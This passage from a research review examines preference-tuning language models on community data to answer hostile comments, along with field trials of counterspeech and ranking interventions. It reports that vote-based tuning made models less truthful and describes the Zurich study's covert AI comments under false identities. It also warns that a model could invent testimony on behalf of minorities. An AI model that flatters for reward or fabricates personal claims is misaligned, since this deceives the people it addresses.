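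The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with ComPO, which gives the model the subreddit's name, and compared it with DPO without the name. They had GPT-4 predict which of two answers would get more upvotes in that subreddit. They then gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit to test whether it was using the name.

| Subject | ComPO beat plain DPO | Wrong name beat right name |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
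| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Using the wrong community name hurt results most in politics, where communities differ most in their values. Adding the name only during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made little difference in most subjects, so the model seems to learn what distinguishes the communities mainly by comparing winning and losing comments.

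Human judges confirmed the result less decisively. Across eight subreddits, they preferred ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and plain DPO's 37.1%. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that naming the community helps groups whose views a general model represents poorly. But they couldn't recruit enough members, so 42% of the judges were new to the subreddit and browsed it for five or ten minutes first.

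The larger problem for hostile exchanges is that Kumar and colleagues kept only posts that ask a question and comments that answer the post directly. This excludes arguments further down the thread, where someone insults a group and someone else objects. A model tuned on these pairs has learned what kinds of answers members of r/Conservative like, but it may have learned nothing about how they would like someone to respond to a bigot.

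The method also treats each community as unanimous, because Reddit publishes vote totals, not individual votes. Kumar and colleagues warn that this could reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the majority. They recommend that deployed systems combine community preferences with controls that users can see and adjust.

### Learning from karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tried to teach language models a more general skill from Reddit, the ability to "read the room". They trained a small reward model on about 360,000 comments from a collection spanning 14,000 communities, with community names removed. A comment counted as rewarding if its karma, the score produced by Reddit users' votes, was at least 40% of the karma of the comment it answered. The reward model labelled 71% of new comments correctly. Scott and Roberts then used reinforcement learning to tune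 six other models to produce text that it rated highly.

Under the 40% rule, the same rebuttal to a hateful comment could get opposite labels depending on how popular that comment was. If the comment has 200 points, a rebuttal needs 80 to count as rewarding. If the community has voted the comment down to −20, the threshold, taken literally, is −8, so a reply that members also disliked can pass.

Scott and Roberts tuned each model twice with the same reward model, once on ordinary chatbot conversations and once on Reddit threads. With chatbot conversations, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in the sixth. With Reddit threads, it fell in three and rose in three. The change in toxicity therefore depended heavily on the conversations used for tuning, and a reward learned from Reddit did not by itself make models more toxic. Recognition of humour improved, but by less than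 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tuning on chatbot conversations also made the models less truthful, lowering all six models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Scott and Roberts attribute this to the votes, which seem to reward what people like to hear. They describe the loss as consistent across all conditions, but three models tuned on Reddit threads scored higher than before. The loss from chatbot tuning still matters for (b), which is valuable only if its fact is right, because a popular rebuttal with an invented fact would earn the same reward.

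In a last experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model the subreddit's name and the time of posting. This improved its karma predictions, but tuning Falcon-1B with it raised toxicity from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas tuning with the original reward model had lowered toxicity to 0.041. Scott and Roberts suggest that the reward model had learned shortcuts, such as which subreddits' users vote more freely, that are irrelevant to how to write. The evidence is weak, because the only other model in the experiment became less toxic with the extra information.

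This seems to contradict ComPO, where the subreddit's name helped, but the two have different aims. ComPO's model writes for a specified community, whereas KARMA is supposed to make a model more polite everywhere. A forum tuning its own model has the same aim as ComPO.

### What moderators keep

Members can only vote on what moderators leave up, so all these datasets reflect the moderators' standard. In *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, Heitmayer (2026) analyses interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 subreddits. Heitmayer compares the moderators' idea of good dialogue with that of deliberation theories, which require participants to be civil and rational and to treat each other as equals.

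The moderators broadly shared the first two requirements but departed from equality. They expected people to break rules and cared about what those people did next. A user who accepted a warning or a short ban and then behaved better had repaired the breach. The moderators thought that users who repeatedly refused to do this were acting in bad faith, and they prioritized excluding them, even though this meant not treating everyone equally. Goddard (2024) also draws on interviews with Reddit moderators in the thesis *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, and reports that they cared less about a violation than about the intention behind it, and used warnings partly to find out what that intention was.

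By this standard, the best reply to the town-hall commenter gives them a chance to repair the remark. Reply (a) might reveal whether the commenter has a real worry, and (b) names the breach and leaves room to withdraw it. Either could work as a first step, and which one was right would depend on the commenter's answer. Methods that score one reply at a time can't learn this, because they use a comment that wasn't removed without the warning before it or the apology after it.

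Whom moderators exclude also shapes the data. If they ban a persistent bigot, the accepted replies become more civil, and a model trained on them benefits. But a member of the minority faith who has stopped being polite after answering the same accusation ten times may also look like someone who refuses to repair a breach. In *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun debates on Reddit, many participants called strong moderation essential for talking across political lines, but one pointed out that moderators are volunteers who "have their own biases".

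Language models may soon make some moderation decisions in place of people. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports on a Reddit tool that uses language models to judge whether a comment violates the intention behind a subreddit's rules. Moderators choose whether it flags comments or removes them automatically. Reddit had tested the tool in over 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year. Where moderators let it remove comments, a developer who trains a model on the remaining comments will partly be training it on another model's preferences and treating them as the community's.

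### Controversial posts that stay calm

Votes and moderation decisions record approval. A developer interested in de-escalation could look instead at how people respond to posts. Seckin and colleagues did this when they searched Reddit for controversial posts that don't draw toxic comments. They trained one small model to predict from a post's text how toxic its comments would be, and another to predict whether people would argue about its subject. The second model learned from human ratings of Wikipedia topics, such as feminism (controversial) and snow leopards (not controversial).

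Controversial posts tended to attract more toxicity (a correlation of 0.48), with many exceptions. Posts about student loans, climate change, healthcare and marijuana were often controversial but calm. Abortion, race, LGBTQ+ rights and religion were among the subjects that drew abuse, so the town-hall thread is the kind that is harder to keep calm.

Among the controversial posts, those with more question marks attracted less toxicity (a correlation of −0.44). More varied vocabulary (−0.18) and more hedging (−0.16) were also linked to less toxicity, but more weakly. "Name-calling" was linked to more toxicity (0.36), but the researchers measured it by counting proper nouns, so a post that merely mentions several politicians would score high. The toxicity figures behind these correlations also appear to be the model's predictions, which had a correlation of 0.70 with actual toxicity, so some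 of the link with question marks may reflect patterns the model had learned.

This seems to favour (a), which ends in a question, but in the Reddit data of Yu, Blanco and Hong, question marks were more frequent in replies to hateful comments when the threads that followed were uncivil. The two findings are compatible, because a question that opens a thread invites strangers to give their views, while one put to someone who has just insulted a minority may sound like a challenge.

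The study by Seckin and colleagues casts doubt on engagement as a sign of acceptance. They note that posts that attract toxicity often stir the strong emotions that keep people on a platform, so showing fewer of them could reduce activity. DGRO counted replies and long threads as acceptance. That may be reasonable in a support group, but in a quarrel, insults often keep the thread going.

### When acceptance is not endorsement

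Acceptance data reflect the tastes of the people who stayed in the community and could vote, post or delete. The table uses a toy example to show how the density of each reply changes with the set of accepted replies.

| Accepted replies | (a) question | (b) rebuttal | (c) insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five: 1, 2, 5, 5, 6 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| Without the two at 5 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.004 |
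| The original five plus three insults at 9 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| A forum where insults are routine: 5, 8, 9, 9, 10 | Under 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

Suppose the two replies at 5 came from members of the minority faith. If abuse had driven those members off the site before they replied, (a) would beat (b), although nobody had changed their mind about either. A developer would conclude that the community prefers sympathetic questions. In the third row, an organised group has posted three insults and voted them up, which is enough to make (c) the favourite. In the last row, the community likes insults without any manipulation, and DGRO would train the model to produce them. SFT on forum text has the same weakness, as the laboratory tests with Reddit and Twitter posts showed.

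Gerard and Volkova anticipate the objection. They say that density describes how norms operate in practice, shaped by power and by the platform's design, and warn against mistaking it for endorsement or consent. This is fair as a claim about the density score, since a researcher could use the score to document that a forum rewards cruelty without approving of that cruelty.

Training uses the description as a target. When DPO is given the more typical reply as the chosen one, it makes the model write more replies like it, just as it would if a rater had endorsed that reply. The method explicitly assumes that what a community repeatedly accepts is likely to match what it prefers. The disclaimer therefore applies to the analysis but not to a model that posts replies.

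Acceptance data still has some advantages. Paid raters bring their own biases, and outsiders may badly misjudge a support group's way of talking. Without it, a small community that can't pay for ratings may have to use a general model that reflects the preferences of people who have never visited the community. If the community is stable and treats its members well, its own habits could be a better guide than outsiders' preferences.

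Gerard and Volkova set conditions for using the method outside research. Developers should tell the community how they use its data, obtain its consent and, where feasible, let members opt out. Members need a way to complain and get mistakes corrected. Someone has to watch for changes in the community's norms, and in sensitive settings people should oversee the model and consult those affected before launch. They advise against using the method across a whole platform, and say small, polarised, fast-changing or harmful communities still need explicit human supervision. A comment section in the middle of a fight about a religious minority is polarised almost by definition, so by their standard it would need that supervision.

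A developer could make the method safer by adding an outside rule, which Gerard and Volkova suggest as future work. If the rule excluded insults before density ranked the rest, (b) would win in the third and fourth rows of the table. The second row would not change, because (a) and (b) both pass the rule and the missing members still aren't counted. Training objectives that protect the worst-served group can't help either, since they need ratings from that group. Someone would have to find the people who left and ask what they would have preferred, which brings back the expense that acceptance data were supposed to avoid.

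## Field experiments with real users

Ratings and votes measure approval, so to find out whether a reply calms anyone, researchers have to post it to a hostile user and watch what that user does next. A few teams have done this, choosing at random which users got a reply. People wrote all the replies, so the results can't show how well a tuned model would do, but they give an idea of how much a single reply can achieve.

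### A bot that answers insults

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, by Libby Hemphill and colleagues, appeared in June 2026 but describes a trial on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. Software scanned new comments for personal insults and found 26,298 users who had posted one. The researchers randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive a reply. The team had written 35 replies in seven styles, and the software picked one at random, regardless of the insult. The software then counted each user's insults over the following week.

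The software recognised only insults aimed at "you". It would have ignored the town-hall commenter, who attacked a group without addressing anyone, but it might well have answered reply (c). In a test, its machine-learning component caught 60% of insults and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless comments. Harmless comments far outnumber insults on most of Reddit, so an 8% error rate could produce many false alarms, although the rule about "you" would have removed some of them.

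Getting a reply made practically no difference to whether a user insulted someone again (an odds ratio of 1.013, where 1 means no effect). A second model, apparently limited to the 9,229 users who did so, predicted how many insults they posted. It has a term of 1.064 for receiving a reply and a term of 0.987 for the interaction between the reply and the user's past insults. Together they give

insults with a reply ÷ insults without = 1.064 × 0.987^p

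where p is the percentage of the user's comments in the previous month that were insults. If the model measures p in percentage points, as its label suggests, the predictions are:

| Insults among the previous month's comments | Predicted effect of a reply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% more insults |
| 2% | 4% more |
| 5% | No difference |
| 10% | 7% fewer |
| 20% | 18% fewer |

The replies reduced insults only among people who were already posting insults in at least one comment in twenty, and slightly increased them among everyone else. In the plain averages, users who got no reply posted 1.14 insults in the following week, while those who got a reply posted between 1.17 and 1.28, depending on its style.

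The share of comments that were insults did not fall either. For frequent insulters, it was slightly higher after a reply. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these users may have become less active without becoming more civil, though they found no difference in how much the two groups commented overall. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that automated replies "can effectively reduce" the rate of insults, but state in a heading that the replies do not affect it.

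#### Comparing the styles

According to the abstract, appreciation worked best. The last two columns of the next table use the same kind of formula for each style, so 0.78 means 22% fewer insults than with no reply.

| Style | Example | Average insults, next week | Ratio if 0% of past comments were insults | Ratio if 10% were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciate | "I love this sub when we stay friendly." | 1.24 | 1.32 | 0.78 |
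| Confront | "Why so many insults?" | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Compromise | "I get what you're saying. Let's try to stay calm though." | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Avoid | "Yikes, this is too much. Watch out people." | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Apologize | "I'm sorry this conversation got so dark" | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Meme | A picture urging calm or respect | 1.17 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Smooth | "Hey man, do you need a hug?" | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

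Appreciation worked well only with frequent insulters, and confrontation worked equally well with them. There was also weak evidence that appreciation made users more likely to insult someone again at least once. The paper advises moderators against compromise, partly because it raised the share of insults among frequent insulters. However, compromise was the only style that clearly reduced the number of insults from users who had rarely insulted anyone.

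None of these comparisons is reliable. Each style went to 258 to 509 users, and only about two in five insulted someone again, so each estimate of the count depends on one or two hundred people. Hemphill and colleagues say they weren't formally testing the individual styles.

Judging by votes, other Reddit users liked the memes and the "avoid" replies best. A bot trained on votes would therefore learn to post memes, even though frequent insulters posted more insults after them.

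Before the trial, a team member posted replies by hand and watched how communities reacted. The team concluded that bots would be unwelcome in forums about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights, where it saw members accepting a baseline of toxicity and teasing. It excluded those forums and any that banned bots. This was considerate, but it means the results don't cover several kinds of forum where insults are routine.

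### Replies to racist posts

Two trials on Twitter dealt with attacks on groups, so they are closer to the town-hall thread. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) picked out English tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic minorities and checked each one by hand. They analyzed 1,350 users who had posted such tweets. Of these, 259 were assigned an empathy message, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this", 269 a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, and 284 a funny animal picture. The other 538 were in a control group that got nothing.

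The table shows the main effects of the empathy message. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect. The adjusted p-value corrects for the number of outcomes tested.

| Outcome | Effect of empathy message | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author deleted the tweet | 8.4 percentage points more likely | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| Xenophobic tweets over four weeks | 1.3 fewer | 0.056 | 0.112 |
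| All tweets over four weeks | 91.6 fewer | 0.039 | 0.112 |

After adjustment, none of the three passed the usual 0.05 threshold, though a joint test across outcomes did (p = 0.017). Humour and warnings had no consistent effect. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a page about the project, reports "around one-third fewer" racist or xenophobic comments, which sounds much firmer than the paper.

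People who got the empathy message seem to have tweeted less about everything. The xenophobic share of their tweets, an outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, did not change significantly. By tweeting less they did less harm, but they may not have become any less hostile.

A developer could misread "empathy" here. The trial tested asking commenters to feel empathy for the people under attack, whereas reply (a) shows empathy for the commenter. The trial therefore offers no support for sympathising with someone who has just posted a racist remark.

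A larger follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), compared three ways of asking for that empathy. It studied 2,102 Twitter users, most of them probably in the United States, who had posted xenophobic tweets. One message asked them to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it targeted. Another asked them to remember being attacked online, and a third said that a friend or colleague from the group had received such tweets and found them hurtful. For comparison, a fourth message only expressed disapproval.

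| Outcome | No reply | Disapproval | The three perspective messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes on the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average retweets | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Only the rise in deletions for the perspective messages is clear after adjustment for multiple tests. The fall in likes is significant only before adjustment. The apparent halving in the last row could easily be chance, because so few later tweets were xenophobic. Remembering an attack on oneself seemed to work slightly better than the other two approaches, but the differences were not significant.

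The likes matter because they come from other people. If a reply makes onlookers less willing to applaud a racist tweet, it does some good even when the author ignores it. (A deleted tweet counted as having no likes, which explains a little of the fall.)

Many authors responded, posting 418 replies to the messages. The researchers classed 225 of them as neutral and 13 as apologetic. In the other 180, the authors repeated the xenophobic claim or attacked the account that had answered them. That is a poor result if judged by what follows in the thread, but the control group had no messages to reply to, so nobody can say whether the thread would have been calmer without the messages.

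Neither Twitter trial tested a reply much like (a) or (b), since no message asked about the author's worries or corrected a false claim. Evidence on plain disagreement comes from an observational study, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, which covers more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Less hate followed when people stated a simple opinion without insults, even without facts, than when they used other strategies. This is mildly encouraging for a reply like (b) without the words "that's prejudice". But the replies weren't randomly assigned, and people may state opinions more often in discussions that are already calmer.

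### Help for the person writing

A model can also help someone write a better comment, without a bot having to reply. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, built a browser extension called ConvoWizard for ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum. When a user starts a reply, a model trained on comments that the forum's moderators removed estimates the risk that the conversation will turn uncivil. The extension doesn't suggest any wording, but as the user types, it updates the estimate every five seconds and turns redder if the draft seems to raise the tension, or green if it seems to lower it.

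In the first phase, 47 people used the tool for a month and then answered a survey. Just over half said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. In the second phase, which 14 people finished, the tool switched itself on or off at random for each discussion. Chang and colleagues compared 334 pairs of drafts, each pair written by the same person at a similar level of risk.

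In tense conversations, people spent an average of 190 seconds on a draft with the warnings and 174 without, a rise of 9%. The time also rose by 7% in calm conversations, but that increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers report it as no effect. Drafts in tense conversations tended to become slightly less risky as people worked on them with the tool and slightly more risky without it. However, the same model that issued the warnings also scored the drafts. One participant kept rewording a reply "until it stopped showing up orange". That person may have written something kinder, or may only have found hostile wording that the model didn't detect.

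The study did not test whether the other people in the thread responded more calmly. Its participants were volunteers who cared about civility. The tool is designed for such people, but a troll could use it to find the most inflammatory wording.

Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, came closer to measuring the other person's response. They paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation for an online chat, and in some pairs gave one person suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for rephrasing messages before sending them. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged the partner's view or made the message more polite, and the writer could use, edit or ignore them. The suggestions improved the reported quality of the conversation and reduced divisiveness, without changing people's views on policy. However, the participants had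 agreed to talk to each other as part of a study, unlike commenters who have just insulted a minority on a news site.

### When to step in

Users complained most often that ConvoWizard gave too many warnings, and 62% of survey participants said false alarms were common. False alarms are riskier for a bot that intervenes publicly, because telling two people to calm down when they were getting along may start a quarrel, while a mistaken private warning only annoys the writer.

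In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) studied how people decide when a conversation needs an intervention. Nine volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time, deciding after each whether to raise an alarm or wait. Half the conversations ended in a personal attack, and the volunteers aimed to raise the alarm before it happened. After some practice, they were about as accurate overall as the best available forecasting model, but they raised false alarms in only 15.6% of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the model. Their caution also led them to miss 44% of the conversations that ended in an attack.

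People raised the alarm at a lower level of risk than the model did, by the model's own estimates, so they were not simply more tolerant of tension. They seem to have been better at recognising tension that would pass. The model's estimate of the risk fell after the next comment in 61% of the cases where the model raised an alarm, but in only 24% of the cases where people did.

Kim and colleagues then let the model wait before raising an alarm. When the risk is high, it simulates how the conversation might continue, and if the conversation could plausibly calm down, it waits for the next real comment. This substantially reduced false alarms without lowering accuracy. But simulated users tend to be easier to calm than real ones, so the method could wait too long in a forum where people rarely back down. The experiment also used finished conversations, so it can't show whether stepping in at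 the chosen moment would have helped.

Preference tuning on pairs of replies can teach a model that one reply is better than the other, but not that silence would have been better than both. A developer would need a separate component to decide when the model should speak, or raters who can choose "no reply".

### Changing what people see

Platforms can also reorder comments without changing them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X over about six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds or, in some groups, added or replaced posts. Two of the five methods used Perspective's bridging attributes, which score qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One moved high-scoring posts and comments up, and the other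 also moved insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage down.

The main outcome was affective polarization. It combines how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other party with how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization | 95% interval |
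|---|---|---|
| Civil posts higher | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Civil posts higher, toxic posts lower | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Political posts that defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Posts that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| More news from reliable sources | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| All five combined | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

Promoting civil posts had no detectable effect by itself. *Upranking Civility*, an entry in the Prosocial Design Network's library of platform designs, therefore describes the evidence for this method as a single null result. Demoting toxic posts as well did reduce polarization, but the trial couldn't distinguish the effects of the two methods. The combined effect was about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because their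 extension couldn't change feeds on phones and because people would adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

The five methods together cut daily time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw more news or posts that defied stereotypes.

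The researchers dropped Perspective's nuance score because it mostly measured how long a comment was. This casts some doubt on the finding that PRISM participants preferred answers with more reasoning and nuance, since the combined score for those qualities may have partly measured length.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* summarizes the project's results on polarization, which differs from hostility in a thread. The team also collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, which could show whether people became less abusive, but it had not yet analysed the text at the time of the summary.

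A similar trial on Bluesky, a smaller social network, suggests that any such change may be modest. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds for two months around the same election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a more diverse feed reduced the toxic content people saw without spoiling their enjoyment, but only modestly affected their own engagement. William Brady, who led the study, concluded that ranking by engagement shapes what people see "more reliably than it shapes individual actions".

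### Consent and disclosure

The people in the feed trial by Stray and colleagues had agreed to take part, but those who received replies on Twitter had not and had no way of knowing they were in an experiment. An ethics committee at ETH Zurich approved both Twitter trials. Hangartner and colleagues ran accounts with a neutral posting history and about 100 followers each. Gennaro and colleagues gave their accounts profile pictures of distant silhouettes and bought each about 900 followers. The Reddit trial also used accounts that looked like ordinary users, and team members built up their history by posting ordinary comments. The Reddit paper mentions neither consent nor an ethics review.

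Researchers keep users unaware of these experiments because people who know that someone is studying their insults will probably behave better, and those who insult others most are unlikely to volunteer. Asking for consent can also leave a study with few participants. Only 14 people finished ConvoWizard's controlled phase.

An experiment on ChangeMyView made the risks plain, although it tested persuasion rather than de-escalation. In April 2025, the forum's moderators told members that researchers from the University of Zurich (not ETH Zurich) had been secretly posting AI-written comments there for months. Some were written under false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules required disclosure of AI-written comments, but the researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting their data. They argued that the experiment would not have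 worked if users had known about it. After an outcry, they decided not to publish the results.

Chang and colleagues had worked on the same forum after proposing their study to the moderators, who discussed it and agreed. The two groups wrote an announcement together, and the moderators pinned it to the top of the forum, where any member could ask questions or object. Other people in the threads still hadn't given individual consent, but they could find out about the study, and a person had decided to post each comment.

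The Twitter messages raise a problem similar to the false identities in the Zurich case. One of the perspective messages begins by mentioning an Asian-American friend who has received similar tweets. A person can say this truthfully, but a language model has no friends, so if it learned to write such messages because they get results, it would be inventing testimony on behalf of a minority. A developer could prevent this by excluding personal claims from the chosen replies. Labelling the bot would also help, but none of these trials compared labelled replies with unlabelled ones, so the effects in the tables may not carry over to a labelled bot.

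### Who and what the trials measured

| Trial | People studied | Hostility measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hemphill and colleagues | Reddit users who had insulted someone | Their insults anywhere on Reddit for a week |
| Hangartner and colleagues | English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets | Their xenophobic tweets for four weeks |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Similar users, probably in the United States | Their xenophobic tweets for four weeks, and their answers to the message |
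| Chang and colleagues | Volunteers on ChangeMyView | None; the trial measured drafting |
| Stray and colleagues | American adults who used social media on a computer | None reported yet |

All five trials took place mainly or entirely in English, so a developer building a model for a Turkish or Hindi forum can't rely on them. The three trials of replies also date from 2019 to early 2022, before Twitter changed its owner, its name and much of its moderation.

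Those three trials tracked only the hostile person, so they leave out most of what matters to a forum that wants calmer discussions, including how the other commenters in the thread behaved after the reply.

Because the effects are small, testing a tuned model requires many hostile comments. Suppose a forum compares one with an ordinary chatbot, and the difference is as large as that between the perspective messages, after which 8.7% of authors deleted their comments, and plain disapproval, after which 6.6% did. The forum would need about 2,500 hostile comments for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A local newspaper might wait years for that many, while a large platform could collect them in days but would be experimenting on thousands of people.

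A tuned model might do better than the replies in these trials because it can respond to what someone wrote. Hemphill and colleagues think that choosing replies at random made their bot look less effective than it could be. But a model that writes a new reply each time can also get a fact wrong or misread a joke, while a team can check every reply on a fixed list of 35 beforehand.

None of these trials asked the people under attack whether a reply had helped them. The Twitter messages were written on behalf of African Americans and Asian Americans, among others, but the researchers measured only what the senders and onlookers did. Stray and colleagues came closest, asking participants whether they had recently seen or experienced something that affected them negatively, but not whether anyone had attacked them because of their race or religion. Across all five feeds, a combined score for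 good and bad experiences fell by 0.049 standard deviations for participants who weren't white and by about 0.032 for white participants, a difference that could be due to chance.

A newspaper could also ask members of the congregation who had read the town-hall thread whether they felt more or less welcome after seeing (a) or (b). Their answers would be the first place to look for any extra burden that civility standards place on the targets of hostility. A trial that counts only deletions and later insults would miss that burden.
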